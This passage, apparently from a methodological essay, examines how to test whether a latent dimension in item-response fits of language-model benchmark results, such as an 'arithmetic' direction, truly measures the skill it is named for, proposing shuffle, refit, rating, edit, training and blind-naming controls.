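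The correlations for individual factors are more relevant, but Maimon and colleagues have an explanation for every outcome. "General language understanding" correlates at 0.70, which they attribute to people valuing comprehension. "Precision and fidelity" correlates at only 0.12, and they say people overlook precision. "Entailment and bias", which is supposed to measure careful inference and resistance to stereotypes, correlates at −0.81, and they say people find cautious, rigid answers less helpful. Each explanation is possible, but if high, low and negative correlations are all acceptable, the comparison can't provide evidence against a name. With only 13 models, a correlation also has to be above about 0.56 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level, and five of the eight are below that.

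The negative correlation could mean that the name is wrong. The models that score highest on "entailment and bias" are Falcon-7B-Instruct and the Koala models, small chatbots from 2023 that one wouldn't expect to lead in careful inference. Two of the factor's main tasks, QNLI and RTE, have only two possible answers, so a habit of favouring one answer could affect scores on both. The Arena comparison would have been a real test only if Maimon and colleagues had predicted, before looking at the ratings, which factors people would reward and by roughly how much.

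## Controls and experiments that separate a skill from what goes with it

A claim that a dimension measures arithmetic needs tests it could fail. JE-IRT's arithmetic direction, which contrasts MMLU's mathematics questions with the rest, is a natural candidate for such tests. Questions that need a calculation also tend to share wording, subject, format and difficulty, so each test has to remove one of these shared features and check whether the direction still separates calculation from recall.

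### Removing the text or the answers

The simplest control repeats the analysis on the text encoder's raw output, before any training on models' answers. If the raw vectors separate calculation from recall just as well, the learned direction may still describe the questions correctly, but it isn't evidence that arithmetic affects which models succeed. Yao and colleagues ran this comparison and got a different ranking of questions from the raw output.

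Raw text vectors can group problems by type even when the encoder has no access to any model's answers. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) plotted the vectors of difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, each combined with its worked solution, and the problems separated clearly into MATH's seven question types.

Much of a text encoder's ability to predict question difficulty may come from recognizing the subject. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of MMLU's 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 language models, then tried to predict it. A text encoder that read each question and its options explained 12.7 percent of the variance in difficulty on held-out questions. The subject label alone explained 13.5 percent, and the two together explained 16.0 percent, so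 the encoder added only about 2.4 percentage points to the label. A score meant to measure arithmetic could also reflect the subject instead of the skill, so it needs to be tested among questions on the same subject.

Another control keeps the text but breaks its link with the answers. Within each benchmark (or each subject, for MMLU), the researcher gives every question another question's column of answers and retrains. This leaves each model's average score unchanged. If the retrained vectors still rank a subject's calculation questions above its recall questions about as well as the original vectors do, the arithmetic label is doubtful. The control works only for fits that use a text encoder. In a free fit, each vector moves with its column of answers, so the shuffle only swaps the questions' names.

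Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested a planning benchmark with eight tasks of 130 questions each. They shuffled the task labels among the questions 1,000 times, then separately shuffled the right and wrong marks 1,000 times while keeping the total for each question and each model. Their two-dimensional model fitted the real data better than every shuffled version, with a cross-entropy of 0.295 against averages of 0.318 and 0.316 for the two kinds of shuffle. These checks rule out chance as the source of the structure, but it could still come from answer format, because the tasks also require different forms of answer and any real difference between tasks would pass the checks.

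Rodriguez and colleagues removed the encoder by fitting from answers alone. Huang and colleagues also fit without the text, but they used the task labels. In their model, each question's difficulty is the sum of a value shared by its task and an individual deviation that the fitting program pulls towards zero, so questions from the same task tend to have similar difficulties. They acknowledge that the benchmark's division into tasks may have contributed to the dimensions they found.

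Difficulty needs its own control. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* includes one in its formula, which sets the log-odds of a correct answer to the model's overall ability plus the question's easiness, minus the distance between the model and the question on the map. The map then has to explain only what overall ability and easiness do not.

### Refitting with other models and benchmarks

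The next check is to retrain the model with different random starting values, then either align the two runs or rebuild the direction in each from the same two groups of questions. The direction fails if other questions' scores along it disagree between runs, because a direction that depends on the starting values can't measure a skill.

Refitting with different models is a harder test. Paquin and Jain split their 1,000 models into random halves, and the difficulties estimated from the two halves correlated at 0.992. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* also refits its models on separate halves and reports strong agreement within each language, so noise probably doesn't explain why a question's discrimination in one language correlates at only about 0.10 with its discrimination in another. Discrimination seems to be reproducible with new models but not with new wording,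 which is evidence against reading it as a measure of what the underlying problem demands.

Splitting the models into halves at random makes this test too easy, because both halves contain closely related models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models cover 50 combinations of base family and size. Keeping each family entirely within one half would show whether a direction reflects something more general than patterns specific to Llama or Qwen.

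However, if a direction doesn't reappear in a refit with newer models, the result can be hard to interpret. The ADeLe Team, which favours scales defined in advance, points out that a statistical fit can't find a capability that nearly all models of a generation share, or one that nearly all lack, because it explains no differences among them. The team attributes the differing results of three earlier analyses, which found three, one and two latent abilities, to changing models and narrow sets of benchmarks. If every model in a new sample can divide 96 by 16, an arithmetic direction could vanish even though it was correctly named. The refit would need calculations hard enough for some of the new models to fail.

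### Rating what each question demands

Researchers can compare a direction with independent ratings of the questions. The most developed set of ratings is in ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a collection of questions from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, using written descriptions with three example questions for each level. The scales run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more, and they include one for quantitative reasoning, one for logical reasoning and five for different kinds of knowledge.

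Five people rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Nature* under the same title.

The scales also cover features of a question that could be mistaken for arithmetic demand. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but the quantitative demand is the same. A separate measure, "unguessability", is 75 percent for a question with four options and close to 100 percent for an open-ended one.

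To test the arithmetic direction, a researcher would correlate questions' scores on it with their ratings for quantitative reasoning, using questions that were not used to define the direction. The comparison would be among questions from the same subject, with the other ratings held constant. If the correlation disappears with these controls, the score probably reflects subject, length or format. A narrower rating scale would be better, because quantitative reasoning is broader than arithmetic.

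Testing within groups can change the result considerably. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) used language models to estimate how well reading questions separate stronger human learners from weaker ones. The best estimate came from the answers of a varied set of language models. Among questions written for the same proficiency level, its rank correlation with the true values was only 0.23, which the paper describes as too weak for calibrating questions. Pooling the levels could have made a method look useful even if it only recognised a question's level.

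Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model solved above one it failed, so guessing gives 0.5. On tasks absent from the training data, the ratings gave an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for a language model fine-tuned on the question text and 0.74 for averaged word vectors. When they held out whole benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.75 for the ratings and much further for the two text-based predictors.

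This would be expected if the ratings describe demands that recur across benchmarks, while the text-based predictors rely partly on clues to which benchmark a question comes from. But the ratings' advantage doesn't all come from skills. Zhou and colleagues expect an important part of the predictability to come from volume, unguessability and a scale for how unusual a question is.

Benchmark names are a poor substitute for ratings. The ADeLe Team compared the demands that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the ratings detected. Nine benchmarks had no overlap, and MATH had 17 percent. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes some limits of ADeLe: the questions in its first version are all text-only, none is rated above level 5, and the data leave out model families such as Claude.

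### Skill maps and the circularity of text-based labels

A skill map goes further than ratings by using the labels inside the statistical model, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench's categories.

Paquin and Jain used the simplest such map of MMLU, assigning each question to either science and technology or everything else, following the benchmark's own division of subjects. The two-dimensional model predicted new answers better than a one-dimensional one, but the two abilities correlated at 0.965, so they share about 93 percent of their variance. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes separable constructs. The constructs are statistically separable, but such a high correlation leaves little room for a distinct arithmetic ability to show up in MMLU scores. A model's arithmetic ability would have to be measured relative to its overall ability.

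They also warn that MMLU's questions are grouped by subject, so the effective sample size is closer to 57 (the number of subjects) than to 14,042 (the number of questions). Their measures of text complexity explained twice as much of the variance in question difficulty in the science subjects as in the others, but arbitrary groups of 19 subjects often produced gaps that large. Any test of the arithmetic direction on MMLU should therefore use the subject, not the question, as the unit of analysis.

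A skill map can be used to test whether a question requires a skill, meaning that models without the skill fail. Arda and colleagues give an example from BBH about people trading books, which requires keeping track of both the events and the objects. Models credited with both skills solved it 74 percent of the time, and models with only one of them 22 to 33 percent. This is a selected example, and models with both skills are probably stronger overall, which could explain some of the gap. Arda and colleagues contrast it with a question for which they say either of two skills is enough. Models with one of those skills answered correctly 97 percent of the time, but models with the other did so only 42 percent of the time, so the second skill does not seem to be enough.

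Huang and colleagues tried to test the same idea statistically. In one of their formulas, the chance of success is the product of a separate chance for each dimension, so a model with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 succeeds 18 percent of the time. This formula predicted held-out answers better than one that adds the abilities, with a cross-entropy of 0.325 against 0.353. They infer that strength in one dimension can't make up for weakness in the other. But their additive formula gives every question the same weights:

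P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

The additive formula is one-dimensional because the sum θ₁ + θ₂ is a single number for each model. The comparison supports having two dimensions, but it can't show whether one ability compensates for the other. Testing that would require an additive formula with a different α for each question.

Liu and colleagues' study of MATH shows how a skill map can become circular. They fitted a cognitive diagnosis model, in which each language model either has or lacks each of 28 skills. A model with every skill a question requires answers it correctly with probability c, and any other model with probability g. The map came from the text in these steps:

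1. An encoder turned each problem and its solution into a vector.
2. A clustering program divided the problems into 28 groups, with a heavy penalty for combining problems of different official types.
3. Gemini 3 Pro named the skill that each group seemed to require, and the researchers checked the names against keywords.
4. The fitting program revised the map using 2,765 models' answers to 903 problems, starting from 90 percent confidence in each entry.

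Every initial group falls within one of MATH's official question types, but the penalty makes this almost inevitable. A good match between the finished map and the problems' topics would also be weak evidence that the map measures skills, since it began as a map of topics.

The answers could still have outweighed the text. Confidence of 90 percent corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. If changing an entry improved the log-likelihood by just 0.001 per model, the total over 2,765 models would be 2.8, which is more than 2.2. Some entries did change. One problem asks for the coefficients of two quadratic equations that share a root. The text had put it under complex numbers, and fitting the answers moved it to "solve equations" and "range of functions". Solving equations is plausible, but the problem has no obvious connection with the range of a function. After seeing the result, Liu and colleagues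 explained it by the relationships between polynomials.

The finished map also leaves a lot unexplained, since a model credited with every required skill still answers correctly only 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 15 percent for a model that lacks one. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with random errors in the initial map, and the method recovered the true map well. But a text encoder would make systematic errors, such as grouping all problems that mention complex numbers. Starting the MATH analysis at 50 percent confidence, which removes the influence of the text, would better test whether the skills come from the answers.

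### Changing the question

An experiment that changes only how much calculation a question needs can show that a score depends on arithmetic, while ratings and maps can only show that the two go together.

One candidate is the question about the sunlight reaching Mercury at two distances from the Sun. An editor could keep the text and replace the numerical options with expressions such as (0.456/0.304)² and 0.456/0.304. The test-taker would still have to know that sunlight weakens with the square of the distance and choose among four options, but wouldn't have to calculate anything.

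If the arithmetic score measures calculation, replacing the answer options with expressions should lower it much more than two comparison edits do. One states the law about sunlight in the question, which removes the need to know it but keeps the calculation. The other only renames the planet. If all three edits lower the score equally, it depends on something other than calculation.

The language models also have to answer the edited questions. JE-IRT can assign each new version a vector from its wording, but those vectors would only show how the network responds to text.

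Huang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on planning. They had named one dimension "operational reasoning", the ability to work out which actions are possible and what they change, and the other "structural enumeration", the ability to work out what can happen over all possible sequences of actions. For questions about which facts can ever become true, they gave the models a verified list of the reachable facts without stating the answer. If the second name is right, the list should have the same effect as raising a model's ability on that dimension alone.

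For Qwen3.5-27B, the complete list raised accuracy on these questions from 55 to 70 percent. Irrelevant text of the same length had no clear effect, and a list altered to support the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 23 points. When Huang and colleagues added the results to their statistical model, the estimate for structural enumeration rose by 0.22 to 0.80, while the change in operational reasoning was indistinguishable from zero. Results for Gemma 4 12B were similar. The team had registered its predictions before the experiment. One of them, that more evidence would always help, was wrong, since a partial list cut Qwen's accuracy to 37 percent.

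This experiment is a much better test of a name than a correlation, but the results support only part of what the name covers. Three tasks define structural enumeration, and only one of them improved substantially. Qwen's score went from 54 to 52 percent on questions about which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan, and from 7 to 10 percent on questions about which actions can ever become possible. Letting the model analyse its failures and try again raised structural enumeration by a similar amount to changing who does the enumeration, and raised operational reasoning as well, although Huang and colleagues conclude that only changing who does the enumeration affects structural enumeration.

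Huang and colleagues also put the same tasks into several formats. On questions about which actions can ever become possible, the models averaged 3 percent when they had to write an answer and about 66 percent when they had four options. On finding the first faulty step in a plan, the figures were 46 and 49 percent. Across six tasks, the advantage of a yes-or-no format had a rank correlation of 0.94 with difficulty on the enumeration dimension. Huang and colleagues say this fits the name they gave the dimension, because a model given a list of options doesn't have to find the candidates itself. However, the advantage also had a rank correlation of −0.89 with accuracy on the written version. The harder tasks had more room to improve, and guessing alone gives 50 percent on a yes-or-no question.

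If the arithmetic scores of word problems changed a lot between lettered and written versions, "arithmetic" would be too broad a name.

### Changing the model

A researcher can also change a language model's skills and check which ability estimate moves. For example, they could train one copy of a small model on arithmetic, a second on printing answers in the accepted form, and a third on an unrelated skill such as recalling medical facts, then test all three on the same questions with the question vectors fixed. Arithmetic training should mainly raise the ability estimate along the direction named "arithmetic". If training on answer format raises that estimate just as much, the name is wrong or at least incomplete.

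The training problems must not resemble the test questions too closely, or a copy of the model could improve by recognising them. Each copy should get the same amount of training, because any further training might make a model more willing to follow instructions.

Huang and colleagues made a simpler comparison, between the same models with and without written reasoning. After adjusting for model size, written reasoning was associated with a rise of 1.81 on operational reasoning and a fall of 0.39 on structural enumeration. The two dimensions evidently respond differently, but this doesn't show that either is correctly named, because writing out the steps can help with calculation, memory and answer format at the same time.

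### Blind naming tests

People who know what a dimension is supposed to measure will usually find examples that fit. A blind test prevents this. Researchers who study topic models, which find themes in collections of documents, use a version called word intrusion, where judges look for the word in a list that doesn't belong.

For question vectors, the judges would see five questions, four with high scores on a direction and one with a low score. If they can't pick out the low-scoring question more often than by guessing, the direction has no meaning that people can recognise. The low-scoring question has to match the others in subject, length, format and difficulty. Otherwise the judges could pick it out because, for example, it is the only question about law.

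Judges who succeed then write down what the other four questions have in common. A separate group uses these descriptions to sort new questions, which tests whether the descriptions work for people who didn't write them. Sets drawn from the raw text vectors should go through the same procedure, because the encoder may already group questions in ways that are easy to describe.

### A worked protocol for arithmetic

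A full test of JE-IRT's arithmetic direction could begin by defining arithmetic in writing as adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing numbers that the question states or the test-taker recalls. Three people who haven't seen the vectors would use this definition to rate 600 questions from 20 non-mathematics MMLU subjects that contain both calculation and recall. Ten of the subjects would be used to define the direction and the other ten to test it.

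To keep difficulty out of the direction, the researcher would scale every vector to length 1 and match the calculation and recall questions on average accuracy. "The gap" in the table is the average difference in arithmetic score between calculation and recall questions. The sample sizes and pass marks are illustrative.

| Test | Rival explanation | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ratings | Subject | 300 questions in the ten test subjects | Correlation with the score of at least 0.3 within subjects |
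| Raw text vectors | Wording | The same 300 questions | Correlation at least 0.1 lower than with the trained vectors |
| Shuffled answers | Wording and subject averages | 20 retrainings | Real correlation higher than all 20 |
| Different models | Habits of one model family | Two fits with no families in common | Scores correlate at 0.7 or more |
| Answers only | The text encoder | A free fit with eight dimensions | Correlation with ratings of at least 0.2 within subjects |
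| Minimal edits | Topic and knowledge | 200 calculation questions, three edits each | Removing the calculation lowers the score by half the gap, and the other edits by less than a fifth |
| Two formats | Answer format | The same 200 questions with written answers | Average score changes by less than a fifth of the gap |
| Training | General improvement or formatting | Five small models, three kinds of training | Arithmetic training has the largest effect in all five |
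| Odd one out | A name chosen to fit | 60 sets of five questions | Judges find it in at least 30 sets |

The real fit would beat all 20 shuffled ones by chance about once in 21 attempts. Arithmetic training would come first in all five models by chance once in 243 attempts, and judges who guessed would find the odd question in about 12 of the 60 sets. The researcher should calculate the margin of error for the correlations by resampling whole subjects. The margin may be wide with only ten test subjects, so the researcher would need more subjects if the result were just above 0.3.

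Vectors for the edited and reformatted questions should come from the free fit, so that the text of a new version can't influence its vector. Each of the 200 questions would have five versions, including the original and the one with written answers. Running them on the 112 models in the EmbedLLM data would produce 112,000 new answers, about 3 percent of the original response matrix. These older models are suitable because many of them make arithmetic mistakes. Current models would need harder calculations.

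A direction that fails only some of the tests might need a narrower name. If it passes everything except the comparison of formats, "arithmetic in multiple-choice questions" would be accurate. If it passes the ratings and the odd-one-out test but fails the shuffle, it describes the wording of calculation questions and shows nothing about the models' abilities. Failing the minimal edits is more serious, because it means the score stays high even after an edit removes the need to calculate.

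### When a name is needed

One objection is that good predictions make all this work unnecessary. Krumdick and colleagues predict benchmark scores with unnamed dimensions. By also accounting for how much text each question requires a model to process, they cut the total from 141,000 tokens (word fragments) to 22,000 for the same average error. A company that wants cheaper benchmark results, or the designer of a router, gains nothing from learning that the third dimension is arithmetic.

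The objection is right about these uses. They all involve questions similar to ones other models have already answered, and a developer can check the predictions directly. A bad name would do no harm because these uses don't depend on it.

The name given to a dimension matters when someone acts on it. A developer who reads that a model is weak in arithmetic may pay for more arithmetic training, which would be wasted if the dimension measured answer format. Benchmark designers need an accurate name before they can say that a high score shows mathematical ability, and researchers need one to remove questions that test something else.

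Dimensions also need names when they are applied to tasks that no model has attempted. If a hospital wants to know whether a model can adjust drug doses, it won't find that task in a response matrix, so someone has to judge that the task requires arithmetic and then look up the model's arithmetic score. If that score measured how reliably the model prints an answer in the accepted form, the model could score well and still get the doses wrong.
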